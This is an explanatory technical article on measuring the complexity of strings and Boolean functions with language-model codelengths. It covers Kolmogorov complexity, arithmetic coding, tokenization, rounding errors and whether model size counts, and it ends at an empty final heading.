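# Measuring complexity with language models and prequential coding

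## What a codelength can say about complexity

A compressed file describes the original in fewer symbols, and the length of the shortest description anyone can find is an estimate of the original's complexity. Researchers use this idea to study whether a given neural network computes a simple function. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Many networks have more parameters than examples, so an enormous number of different functions would fit the examples equally well, and training ends at one of them. If training usually ends at a simple function, that would partly explain why trained networks give good answers on inputs outside the training data. Testing this explanation requires a way to measure how simple a function is.

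### From a function to a string

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions small enough to write out in full. Their networks take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return a single 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a string of 128 bits, one for each combination, completely specifies a function. There are therefore 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), gives the string 0110 as an example with two inputs. The inputs are ordered 00, 01, 10, 11, so this function returns 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

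*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), an earlier paper on the same kind of network, warns that a function's output string depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. For example, the function that copies its first input outputs 64 zeros followed by 64 ones when the inputs are in ascending binary order, but a random-looking string when they are shuffled. Mingard and colleagues reply that a complicated ordering would itself have to be described. An arbitrary ordering of 128 items takes about 716 bits to specify, more than five times the length of the string, while "count upwards in binary" takes a line of code. So fixing an input order is harmless as long as the order is simple and everyone uses the same one.

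With that settled, the question about a network has become a question about a string of 128 bits. How complex is it?

### Kolmogorov complexity

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts with three sequences of 10,000 bits each. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. In the third, zeros are about four times as common as ones but the order is otherwise random, so a description that uses this imbalance needs about 7,200 bits.

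Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact. For a fixed programming language, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string x. The definition carries over to functions: Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, define K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes f. (Some authors write C(x) for this plain version and keep K(x) for a variant in which no valid program is the beginning of another. The variant is slightly larger, and nothing below turns on the difference.)

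The conditional form, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x as input. Conditioning on the inputs hardly matters for the seven-input functions, since a very short program can generate the list of 128 inputs, but it matters a great deal for a network that labels photographs. Nobody can enumerate all possible photographs, so the output string has to be the list of labels on some fixed set of them. That list may look like noise on its own even when the labels follow from the photographs by a fairly compact rule, and K(labels | photographs) is then the quantity of interest. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, measured datasets this way, encoding the labels for a receiver who already has the inputs.

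A program can always contain the string verbatim, so K(x) never exceeds the length of x by more than a constant. Most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. Any code can shorten at most a fraction 2^−k of the strings of a given length by more than k bits. For example, Grünwald notes that the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a fair-coin sequence is below one in a million. A function drawn uniformly at random from the 2^128 would therefore almost certainly have an output string that needs close to 128 bits. This is the baseline for judging whether a function is simple.

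However, no program can compute K. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose some program could compute K(x) for every string x. Another program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m. This second program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number m, which takes about log2 m bits to write down. If m is a million, writing it down takes only about 20 bits, yet the program prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. When m is large enough, the second program is shorter than m bits, which is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

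One can still approximate K from above by running every program up to the length of x (plus a constant) for some number of steps, keeping the shortest one that has printed x, and repeating this with more steps. The estimate never rises and reaches K(x) in the limit, but there is no general way to tell when it has. Vitányi adds that for any time limit and any size of error, there are infinitely many strings for which the estimate is still too high by at least that much. No computable procedure converges to K from below.

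Finding a short description of a string proves that the string is simple, but failing to find one does not prove that it is complex, because the string may have a kind of regularity that the search did not cover.

The choice of "fixed programming language" is another difficulty. By the invariance theorem, changing from one general-purpose language to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The constant becomes negligible for long strings, but Grünwald points out that the theorem has little force for short ones, and 128 bits is short. When Vitányi criticised a method that estimates K by running very small Turing machines, he put the additive constant in the theorem behind that method at much more than 100 bits. A constant of that size could reverse the ranking of any two 128-bit strings. In the running example, we can reasonably hope for a comparison under one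 code, fixed beforehand, and some sign that other sensible codes agree.

### Codes and probabilities

The step from complexity to prediction goes through a simple correspondence between codes and probabilities. A prefix code gives each symbol a codeword such that no codeword is the beginning of another, which lets a reader split a message into symbols without any separators. Grünwald's example has three symbols:

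a → 0, b → 10, c → 11

2^−1 + 2^−2 + 2^−2 = 1

If c had the codeword 01 instead, the message 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca". The second line is an instance of the Kraft inequality. For any prefix code with codeword lengths L(x), the sum of 2^−L(x) over all symbols is at most 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies this inequality has a prefix code. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves this with a picture in which each codeword of length L is a piece of the interval from 0 to 1 with width 2^−L. A prefix code is a set of pieces that do not overlap, so a code exists whenever the pieces fit into the interval.

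Positive numbers that sum to at most 1 can serve as probabilities. The code above corresponds to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, with shorter codewords for likelier symbols. Conversely, any probability distribution Q has a prefix code that uses −log2 Q(x) bits for x, rounded up. Rounding adds at most one bit to an entire string if the code assigns codewords to whole strings rather than individual symbols.

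This is why a predictor is also a measuring instrument. A predictor, in the sense used here, is any rule or network that gives a probability for the next symbol from the symbols before it. Multiply the probabilities it gave to the symbols that actually came and the product is Q(x); take −log2 of each and add them up, and the sum is the codelength of the string. (A method called arithmetic coding turns the probabilities into an actual bit string of almost exactly this length.)

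Suppose a function of seven inputs returns 1 on only eight of the 128 combinations. A predictor that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position uses one bit for each output, or 128 bits in total. This is the uniform code, which represents finding no structure. A predictor that always gives 0 a probability of 0.9 uses 0.15 bits for each of the 120 zeros and 3.3 bits for each of the eight ones. The total is only about 45 bits because the predictor matches the string well. On a string with 64 zeros and 64 ones, the same predictor uses about 222 bits, far more than the uniform code, because it confidently predicts 0 and is wrong half the time.

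The codelength is the length of an actual description of x, so adding the length of a program that computes the predictor gives an upper bound on K(x). The program's length matters because, as Grünwald notes, anyone who has already seen a string can design a code that assigns it the codeword "1". A codelength is therefore informative only if the code was fixed before the data came in, or if the code's description is included in the total.

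### Solomonoff's prior and simplicity bias

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff asked how likely a computer is to print a given string x if its program consists of random bits. Each program of length l comes up with probability 2^−l, so the answer is the sum of 2^−l over all programs that print x. This is Solomonoff's prior, also known as the universal distribution or algorithmic probability. The shortest program contributes most, and Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that −log2 of the sum equals K(x) up to a constant. The prior can also be used for prediction, since the probability that x continues with y is the prior of xy divided by the prior of x. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) describes the prior as a weighted average of all computable predictors, in which a predictor with a program of l bits has weight 2^−l. The average's codelength on a string of any length therefore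 exceeds that of any particular predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program. The prior would be the ideal reference compressor (the compressor or predictor used to measure the complexity of something else), but like K, it is uncomputable.

Some computable systems behave a little like it. They show simplicity bias, a tendency to produce, or give higher probability to, functions or strings of low complexity. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* states this bias as an upper bound. When a system is given random inputs, the probability of an output x is at most about 2^−aK̃(x), up to a constant factor, where K̃(x) is a computable estimate of the complexity of x, usually from a compressor, and a is a positive constant fitted to the system. The paper lists RNA and protein shapes, finite state machines, differential equations and deep neural networks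 as examples. Mingard and colleagues studied the bias in neural networks by treating randomly drawn parameters as the input and the resulting function as the output. Because the bound is only an upper limit, complex outputs must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too.

Any such claim is relative to the K̃ in it, which brings the choice of compressor back in.

### File compressors and learned predictors

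*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) divides compressors by the kind of structure they exploit. Dictionary methods, which include gzip and most everyday tools, replace repeated text with a reference to its earlier occurrence. Statistical methods estimate how probable each symbol is and give common symbols shorter codes. Gzip also does some of this after replacing the repeats. Repeated substrings and uneven frequencies account for much of the structure in ordinary files, but structure can take other forms. A short program can generate the first million bits of π, but a file compressor can't shorten them because they contain no more repetition than chance would produce.

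Delétang and colleagues mention that the header a standard compressor writes can be larger than the compressed data, which is a problem for short strings such as a 128-bit (16-byte) output. Work on small functions therefore uses the counting rule inside such a compressor without the file format. The usual choice is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is based on how many distinct phrases the algorithm cuts the string into.

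Different complexity measures agree fairly well on small Boolean functions. Mingard and colleagues report that a function's Lempel–Ziv complexity correlates well with the size of the smallest logical expression for it and with how often a flipped input flips the output, though they knew of no such comparison for the standard image datasets. The absolute values are harder to compare. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) examines five practical measures on binary strings, and a "bit" of complexity is not the same amount under two of them. For strings of 200 bits, the scale used runs from 1 to 210 under context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits just before it, and from about 30 to 577 under the block decomposition method, which looks up short blocks in a table of precomputed complexities.

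They also explain that such disagreements are easy to miss because randomly drawn strings are nearly all complex under every measure. Two measures can therefore agree on almost every string in a random sample and still disagree on the simple ones. Their remedy is to sample evenly across the complexity levels of one measure and score the same strings with the other. If many strings are complex under measure A but simple under B, and hardly any are complex under B but simple under A, then B detects the regularities that A detects and others besides.

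A learned predictor is appealing because nobody has to decide beforehand which regularities count. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, picks up spelling, grammar and facts because they all help it predict, and each shortens the code. Hurwitz and colleagues report that on a standard benchmark of one gigabyte of Wikipedia, gzip compresses the text to about 323 megabytes, while the best entry as of September 2026, which relies on neural networks, compresses it to about 97 megabytes. Both figures include the size of the program.

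There are two ways to use a neural predictor, and the resulting codelengths mean different things. A frozen predictor was trained on other data, and its parameters stay fixed while it encodes the string. It can still adapt to patterns within the string, because each prediction takes the preceding symbols into account, but its predictions also depend on what it learned in training. Its codelength is therefore more like a conditional complexity K(x | parameters) than like K(x). For example, a language model trained on pages that list the digits of π might encode the opening digits in very few bits, but the short codelength would reflect its training data more than any property of π.

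An online predictor starts from random parameters and trains on the data it encodes. It predicts each item in turn, encodes the item using that prediction, and then trains on it. The receiver doesn't need a copy of the parameters because it starts from the same random seed and repeats the same training on the items decoded so far. The total number of bits is the prequential codelength. For the seven-input function, the network would predict the hundredth output after training on the first 99 input–output pairs. The early outputs take about one bit each, as under the uniform code, and the network saves bits only once it has learned a rule. It can therefore save few bits on a 128-bit string, but many more on a dataset of a million labels.

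Online coding also takes more computation than coding with a frozen model, because it trains the network once to encode the data and again to decode it. Delétang and colleagues chose frozen models for their experiments partly because large language models were already available and needed no further training.

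## Computing a string's codelength with a language model

Measuring a string with a frozen language model takes one run of the model and some addition. For the 128 outputs of a seven-input function, the steps are:

1. Write the string as text, for example as 128 digits with spaces between them.
2. Split the text into tokens. A token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary, which typically holds between 30,000 and 150,000 characters, word fragments and whole words.
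3. Put the model's start token in front and run the model on the whole sequence. At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. At each position, take −log2 of the probability of the token that actually came next, and add up the results.
5. Compare the total with the uniform code, which is 128 bits here.

For tokens t1 to tn and a model Q, the codelength is

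L = −log2 Q(t1) − log2 Q(t2 | t1) − … − log2 Q(tn | t1, …, tn−1)

One run of the model is enough because we already have the whole string, and each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. Most software reports natural logarithms, often averaged over the tokens. To convert an average to a total codelength in bits, we multiply it by the number of tokens and divide by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). Without the division, the uniform code for 128 binary digits would appear to be 89 bits long.

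Every term has to use all the earlier tokens. Yan, Liu and colleagues tried to save time by predicting several tokens at once from the same preceding text (*The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, 2026). Predicting six tokens at a time made the compressed output two to three times as long. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the method cannot use the information that the first tokens of a group carry about the later ones.

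The codelength also depends on which model predicts the text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed text written by language models. Adding small sets of parameters trained on one kind of text to the compressing model halved the codelength. A codelength therefore means little unless it is reported with the exact version of the model.

### Arithmetic coding

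Arithmetic coding turns the model's probabilities into an actual bit string. It represents the string being encoded as an interval between 0 and 1. At each step, it divides the current interval in proportion to the predicted probabilities, with the part for symbol 0 on the left and the part for symbol 1 on the right, and keeps the part for the symbol that occurs.

Take the string 011, and suppose that the predictor gives its three symbols the probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9.

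Start: [0, 1)

0, with probability 0.8: [0, 0.80)

1, with probability 0.5: [0.40, 0.80)

1, with probability 0.9: [0.44, 0.80)

The final interval has width 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is the probability of the whole string. The codelength is −log2 0.36 = 1.47 bits.

A binary code word also stands for an interval, all numbers whose binary expansion begins with it. To turn the string's interval into bits, we find a code word whose interval fits inside it. The code words 0 and 1 cover [0, 0.5) and [0.5, 1), and neither fits inside [0.44, 0.80). The code word 10 covers [0.5, 0.75), which does fit, so 10 encodes the string in two bits.

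The decoder reverses this with the same predictor. It starts with 0.5, the lower end of the interval for 10. The first prediction splits the range at 0.8, and 0.5 lies to the left, so the first symbol is 0. The next two splits are at 0.40 and 0.44, and 0.5 lies to the right of both, so the second and third symbols are 1. The decoder also needs a stopping rule, which can be an agreed length of three or a special symbol that ends the string.

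An L-bit code word covers an interval of width 2^−L, and any interval of width w contains one of these intervals if 2^−L is at most w/2. The output is therefore less than two bits longer than −log2 w. This overhead is added once per string rather than once per symbol, which matters when the predictor gives each symbol a high probability. For example, if 128 symbols have codelengths of 0.05 bits each, their total is 6.4 bits, and arithmetic coding can store them in 8 bits. A code with a separate code word for each symbol would need at least 128 bits.

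In practice, coders represent probabilities as whole numbers instead of fractions. Yan and colleagues convert each probability into an integer out of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) and give each of the roughly 151,000 tokens at least 1, so that every token can be encoded. This rounding adds at most about 0.013 bits to a token's codelength and limits any token's codelength to 24 bits.

None of this is necessary for an estimate. We only want to know how long the description is and already have the string, so there is nothing to decode. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same fact and uses the negative log-probability as the codelength, up to a constant.

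Using the size of a compressed file could make the estimate worse, since some coders compress less in order to run faster. Yan and colleagues also tested a simpler coder that records only how highly the model ranked each token. It decoded 10–20% faster than arithmetic coding on the same system, but it uses at least two bits for every token, however confident the model is. A string of 128 zeros with one token per digit would take at least 256 bits under this coder, twice as many as under the uniform code.

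### Rounding errors

Decoding only works if the decoder computes exactly the same probabilities as the encoder. If they split an interval at slightly different places, the encoded number can fall on the wrong side of the decoder's split. The decoder then outputs a wrong token, uses it as context for its next prediction, and usually gets everything after it wrong.

Computers don't guarantee such agreement because they round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. Yan and colleagues give an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where (2048 + 1) − 2048 comes out as 0 because the format cannot represent 2049 and rounds it to 2048, while 2048 + (1 − 2048) comes out as 1. A language model computes many long sums, and the order in which a graphics processor adds the terms depends partly on how much data it processes at once. An encoder that processes a block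 of text in one go can therefore get slightly different probabilities from a decoder that has to proceed token by token, even on the same machine. Yan and colleagues solved this by rewriting the relevant operations so that they always add terms in the same order.

Decoding is harder on a different machine from the one that encoded the file. In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook Pro and decompressed them on another with a different chip. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decoded correctly, even though both laptops ran the same version of Llama 3.1.

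Armstrong et al. (2026), in *Investigating the Fundamental Limit*, propose rounding the model's raw scores to a coarser grid before computing probabilities, so that tiny differences disappear. Rounding alone can fail, because two nearly equal numbers can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Adler and Tang's method handles these cases with an extra bit that indicates to the decoder when the encoder's value is close to a boundary. With a tolerance large enough for the two laptops, every file decoded correctly, but the tolerance increased the compressed size of a Wikipedia extract from 7.8% to 24.9% of the original.

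An estimate avoids this overhead, since a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the sum. The setting that worked for the laptops guarantees correct decoding if the raw scores on the two machines differ by no more than 0.02. A difference of that size changes a token's codelength by at most 0.06 bits, or about 7 bits over 128 tokens if every error goes in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions normally cancel to a large extent, but a difference of one or two bits between strings measured on different machines is not good evidence that one is simpler.

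When a model generates text, these errors are visible only if they change which token the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore compares token probabilities across repeated runs. Repeating a codelength measurement likewise shows how much the codelength varies. Higher precision can also reduce the errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of a sum that depends on the order of its terms in a 16-bit format but not in a 32-bit one. When comparing strings, it is simplest to use the same machine, software, precision and batch size throughout.

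### Digits, separators and the start token

The way we write the string can matter far more than rounding. Wang and Fritz (2024), in *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors*, compressed gradients, the numbers that determine how training changes a network's parameters. Each gradient was a 32-bit number. They wrote the same data in several formats and measured the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

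| Format | TinyLlama 1.1B | OpenLLaMA 3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each byte as one character | 117% | 72% | 109% |
| Hexadecimal digits, no separators | 36% | 37% | 72% |
| Hexadecimal digits, a space between numbers | 39% | 32% | 32% |

For comparison, gzip compressed the data to 42%, or 47% when it compressed the data in 512-byte pieces. Someone who had tried only the first format with Llama 2 would have concluded that the data had no structure. Adding spaces greatly improved Llama 2's compression but made TinyLlama's slightly worse, so the best format depends on the model.

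An unfamiliar format makes the codelength too long. This is clear when the total exceeds the uniform code, because the model's predictions are then worse than uniform guessing. But the total can be much too long even when it is below the uniform code, as Llama 2's 72% was, and only a comparison with other formats would reveal this.

The start token has a smaller effect. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the string's first token needs a token before it. Wang and Fritz put the start token there and do not count it as compressed data, since it is the same for every string. If we leave it out, most software returns no probability for the first token, and the codelength comes out too short. The difference is about one bit if the model splits nearly all its probability evenly between 0 and 1, but it can be 17 bits or more if the model gives all 151,000 tokens equal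 probability. We can catch this error by checking that the sum has as many terms as the string has tokens.

If any other text precedes the string, such as an instruction that binary digits follow, the result is the string's codelength given that text. This is not a problem if the text is the same for every string and was fixed beforehand.

### Restricting the alphabet

Even if a string contains only zeros and ones, a language model gives some probability to every other token in its vocabulary, which makes the codelength longer. Suppose it gives 0.3 to the token 0, 0.2 to the token 1 and 0.5 to all the others combined. If the next symbol is 0, encoding it takes 1.74 bits. We can instead ignore the other tokens and divide the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum, which turns 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.6 and 0.4. Encoding the same symbol then takes 0.74 bits.

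This renormalisation never makes the codelength longer. If the legal tokens have total probability m, it saves −log2 m bits at that position, which is exactly one bit in the example. Most of the saving usually comes at the beginning, before the model has seen enough digits to expect more of them. Without renormalisation, the extra bits hardly matter for a long file, but for 128 symbols they could hide the differences we want to measure. They show up in a plot of bits per symbol against position, where even a string of zeros may take several bits per symbol at first.

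If the spaces between digits are separate tokens, the same rule applies to them. A space is the only legal token at its position, so it has probability 1 and adds nothing to the codelength.

The receiver must be able to work out the set of legal symbols without seeing the string. The set of 0 and 1 meets this condition for every Boolean function. If we allowed only the symbols that actually occur, a string of 128 zeros would have a codelength of zero, but the receiver would first need to know that the string contains no ones. This kind of mistake makes the codelength too short, and testing on random strings reveals it, because no valid code can shorten them on average. Delétang and colleagues included random data in their tests for comparison. The pretrained models they used encoded it at between 100.8% and 108.8% of its original size, which is consistent with a valid code.

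Renormalisation is riskier when the restriction comes from the software. Delétang and colleagues could obtain only the 100 most probable tokens at each position from their large models, so they rescaled those probabilities to sum to 1. They report that the 100 tokens cover nearly the whole distribution. However, rescaling slightly shortens the codelength of every listed token and gives any other token probability zero, and so an infinite codelength. Leaving unlisted tokens out of the sum would count the most surprising parts of a string as zero bits. A complete code needs some way to encode these tokens. The rank-based coder of Yan and colleagues, for example, uses 20 bits for any token outside the model's top 32.

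### Many tokenizations of one string

A token vocabulary often allows several ways to write the same text. If it has tokens for all binary strings of up to three digits, 0110 can be split in seven ways, including 0+1+1+0, 01+10 and 011+0. A string of 128 digits has more than 10^33 such tokenizations. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines the probability of a character string as the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that decode to it.

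The usual procedure scores only the canonical tokenization, the one that the model's tokenizer produces. This leaves out the probability that the model assigns to the string's other tokenizations, so the resulting codelength is an upper bound on the exact one.

Computing the full sum is impractical in general. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The paper also estimates the sum by sampling tokenizations. In many cases the canonical tokenization had nearly all the probability, but in some the estimated total was meaningfully higher than the canonical tokenization's probability. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) continues this work on sampling. Even when the probability estimate is unbiased, the codelength computed from it is too long on average,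 because the negative logarithm is convex. More samples reduce this error, so if the codelength keeps falling as samples are added, it has not yet converged.

For text with only a few legal symbols, we can avoid the sum. If the only legal tokens are the single digits 0 and 1, each binary string has exactly one tokenization, and after renormalisation the probabilities of all 128-digit strings sum to 1. But digits may rarely be split this way in the training data. If the tokenizer always encodes 011 as a single token, the token 01 is never followed by the token 1 in training, and the model may give that continuation a very low probability even if 011 is common. The codelength is then too long for the patterns that were frequent enough to get their own token. Putting spaces between the digits prevents this merging, so the single-digit tokenization stays canonical.

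The harm from an unusual tokenization is hard to predict. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares a model's outputs on canonical, random and character-by-character tokenizations of the same string, so any difference must come from the tokenization. As the title indicates, the effect varies with the text's language. The same comparison would work for output strings.

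Another approach is to convert the model into one that predicts one byte at a time. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a model over tokens has a statistically equivalent byte-level counterpart. The codelength then no longer depends on where the tokenizer splits the string, and we can see how many bits each character takes.

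Tokenization also affects comparisons between models. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions, and each is harder, so models with different vocabularies should be compared by bits per original symbol rather than bits per token. Even with this correction, the vocabulary a model was trained with affects how well it compresses. Delétang and colleagues trained small networks on Wikipedia text, once with single characters and once with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. The larger vocabulary reduced the compressed size from 22.9% to 19.3% of the original for a network with 200,000 parameters, but increased it from 6.4% to 9.0% for one with 38 million.

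### Context length and chunking

A language model can use only a limited number of preceding tokens. Longer strings have to be split, which increases the codelength because the model can no longer use earlier patterns. Suppose a random block of 5,000 bits occurs twice in a row. A short program can copy the first block, so the complexity is not much more than 5,000 bits. A model limited to the previous 2,048 symbols can't detect the repetition, so its codelength would be about 10,000 bits.

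The simplest method cuts the string into chunks and encodes each one from scratch. Delétang and colleagues used chunks of 2,048 bytes, and also tested ordinary compressors with and without chunking. On one gigabyte of Wikipedia, chunking increased gzip's output from 32.3% of the original size to 48.1%. It increased the output of LZMA2, the method behind 7-Zip, from 23.0% to 50.0%, so LZMA2 went from compressing better than gzip to compressing worse. Comparing a language model with a file compressor is therefore a fair test of which predicts better only if both see the same chunks.

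The other extreme is a sliding window, which gives the model as much of the preceding text as it can take before every prediction. This is more accurate but requires far more computation. Yan and colleagues compromised by dropping all but the most recent 512 tokens whenever the context reached 1,024, so every prediction after the first 512 tokens had at least 512 tokens of context. However, they also split every file into 256 separate streams to keep the processor busy. Their test files were about one megabyte each, so a stream contained only about four kilobytes.

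A chunking problem shows up as a codelength per symbol that jumps at the start of every chunk and then falls again. If doubling the chunk length noticeably shortens the total codelength, the chunks were too short.

A string of 128 digits fits into any current model's context, but it is short, and the model needs some of it to find the pattern. Delétang and colleagues found that most compression rates improved quickly as sequences got longer. A longer string may therefore take fewer bits per symbol only because the model had more context to adapt to, so it is best to compare strings of the same length.

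Each string also needs its own context. If two output strings share a context, the model can use the first to predict the second, so the second string's codelength estimates its conditional complexity given the first. This codelength will be too short if the two functions resemble each other, and will change if we swap the strings.

### The order of the outputs

Switching between simple orderings of the inputs hardly changes their Kolmogorov complexity, but it can affect a real predictor much more. For example, Delétang and colleagues turned image patches into strings row by row, which put vertically neighbouring pixels a whole row apart and the last pixel of one row next to the first pixel of the next. They note that this loses some of the two-dimensional structure.

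The parity function shows how large the effect can be. It returns 1 when an odd number of its seven input bits are 1. If we list the inputs by counting upwards in binary, the outputs begin 01101001, with no obvious repetition. We can instead list them in Gray code, a standard ordering in which each input differs from the previous one by a single bit. Every step then changes the parity, so the outputs alternate between 0 and 1.

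Suppose a predictor always gives a probability of 0.9 to the opposite of the last symbol. In Gray code order, it is right every time after the first symbol and needs about 20 bits for the 128 outputs. In binary order, it is right 85 times and wrong 42 times, so it needs about 153 bits, more than the uniform code. The codelengths differ even though the function is the same and both orderings are simple.

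Shuffling the string randomly would usually make the codelength longer still, because it destroys the patterns that depend on position. But it doesn't change the proportion of ones, so a predictor that gives 0 the same probability at every position needs the same number of bits for any order. Comparing a string's codelength before and after shuffling therefore shows roughly how much of the saving came from the order of the symbols and how much from their frequencies.

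We can try several orderings and keep the shortest result, as long as the description includes which ordering we chose. Choosing one of four orderings adds two bits. If we count in binary but let the seven inputs take any rank from most to least significant, there are 5,040 orderings, and specifying one takes 12.3 bits. If we choose among text formats after seeing the results, the description has to include that choice too.

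## Deciding whether the size of the model counts

The receiver needs the model as well as the input order, and the model is usually far larger than everything else in the description. Whether to count it depends on whether we want to bound the string's own Kolmogorov complexity or compare strings.

### A bound that includes the model

Let K(Q) be the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of a predictor Q. A program that prints x can then consist of three pieces: a fixed arithmetic decoder, the program for Q, and the arithmetic code of x under Q, which is less than two bits longer than −log2 Q(x). The decoder has to know where the program for Q ends and the code for x begins. One solution is to put the length of Q's program in front, with every binary digit written twice, and then 01 as an end mark. A length of five (101 in binary) becomes 11001101, and the end mark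 is recognisable as the first pair of unequal digits. This takes about 2 log2 K(Q) bits, so

K(x) ≤ −log2 Q(x) + K(Q) + 2 log2 K(Q) + c

where c covers the decoder and other fixed costs and depends on neither x nor Q. Goldblum and colleagues derive the same inequality for the labels of a dataset given its inputs. Dividing it by the number of labels shows that the model's share shrinks as the dataset grows, so any fixed model that predicts labels better than guessing eventually compresses them.

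A single output string is much too short to offset the size of the model. Nobody knows K(Q) for a large language model, but we can bound it by the size of the parameter file plus the code that runs the network. At 16 bits per parameter, 7 billion parameters take 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. The term 2 log2 K(Q) adds only 73 bits, and encoding a 128-bit string with the model adds perhaps 40. The string's complexity is therefore at most about 112 billion bits. This bound is true but useless, because a program that contains the string verbatim needs only 128 bits plus a constant. Using the same model for many strings hardly helps. Even if it saved all 128 bits on every string, we would need 875 million strings to offset the size of the parameters.

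Compressing the parameter file doesn't reduce its size much. When Delétang and colleagues compressed the parameters of a small network, gzip left 92.2% of the original size and LZMA2 left 89.1%. The receiver could instead recreate the parameters by repeating the original training, but then the description would have to include the training data, which for a large language model usually takes more space than the parameters.

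### Leaving the model out

If we drop K(Q), the remaining codelength is an upper bound on the conditional complexity K(x | Q), again up to a constant. A codelength of 40 bits then does not mean that a 40-bit program can print the string without access to Q.

Differences in codelength between strings are meaningful whether or not the model's size is counted. Suppose the same model gives string A a codelength of 40 bits and string B a codelength of 75 bits. Including the model adds the same 112 billion bits to both totals, so the difference is 35 bits either way, and the model gives A a probability 2^35 (about 34 billion) times as high as B's. K(A) isn't necessarily smaller than K(B), though, because the model may have missed a regularity in B. The comparison also depends on the model's biases, including any it shares with the network under study.

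Model size no longer cancels when the two codelengths come from different models. If A takes 40 bits under a small model and B takes 35 under a large one, the difference in model size could be many times larger than the five-bit difference in codelength. If we fix two models beforehand, we can encode each string with whichever model gives the shorter code, adding one bit to identify the model.

### Raw and adjusted compression rates

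In 2023, Delétang and colleagues reported both a raw and an adjusted compression rate. The raw rate is the compressed size divided by the original size. The adjusted rate adds the size of the model's parameters, at two bytes each, to the compressed size before dividing. They assembled one gigabyte each of text, images and speech, and encoded the data in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. The text came from Wikipedia. The images were greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the speech came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

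The models were Llama 2 and Chinchilla, both pretrained mainly on text, and small transformers that the researchers trained on the first 100 megabytes of the Wikipedia data. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.) The networks could take only 128 different characters as input, so the researchers halved the value of every image and audio byte and stored the lost bit separately. One eighth of the image and audio data therefore went into the output uncompressed.

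The abstract reports that Chinchilla 70B compresses the ImageNet patches to 43.4% of their size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and LibriSpeech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The detailed results in the same paper put Chinchilla at 48.0% and 21.0% instead. It is ahead of PNG and FLAC with either pair of numbers. The table below uses the detailed results, with all data in chunks:

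| Compressor | Text, raw | Text, adjusted | Images, raw | Speech, raw | Random data, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1% | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% | 100.1% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9% | 1,408.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 103.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 14,008.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% |

The small transformers expanded images to about twice their size. They had trained only on Wikipedia, so they gave very low probabilities to byte sequences that don't look like Wikipedia text. The large models had also trained mainly on text, but they could adapt to each chunk while predicting it.

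Including the parameters reverses the ranking. Llama 2's 14 gigabytes add 1,400 percentage points to its compression rate on a one-gigabyte dataset. LZMA2 reached 23.0% on the same text without chunking, so Llama 2 saves about 0.14 bytes more per byte of text. If both rates stayed the same on more text, Llama 2's total size, including parameters, would match LZMA2's after about 100 gigabytes, and Chinchilla 70B's would after about 950. For small transformers, Delétang and colleagues found that each dataset size has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bits than they save through better prediction.

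### Later compressors

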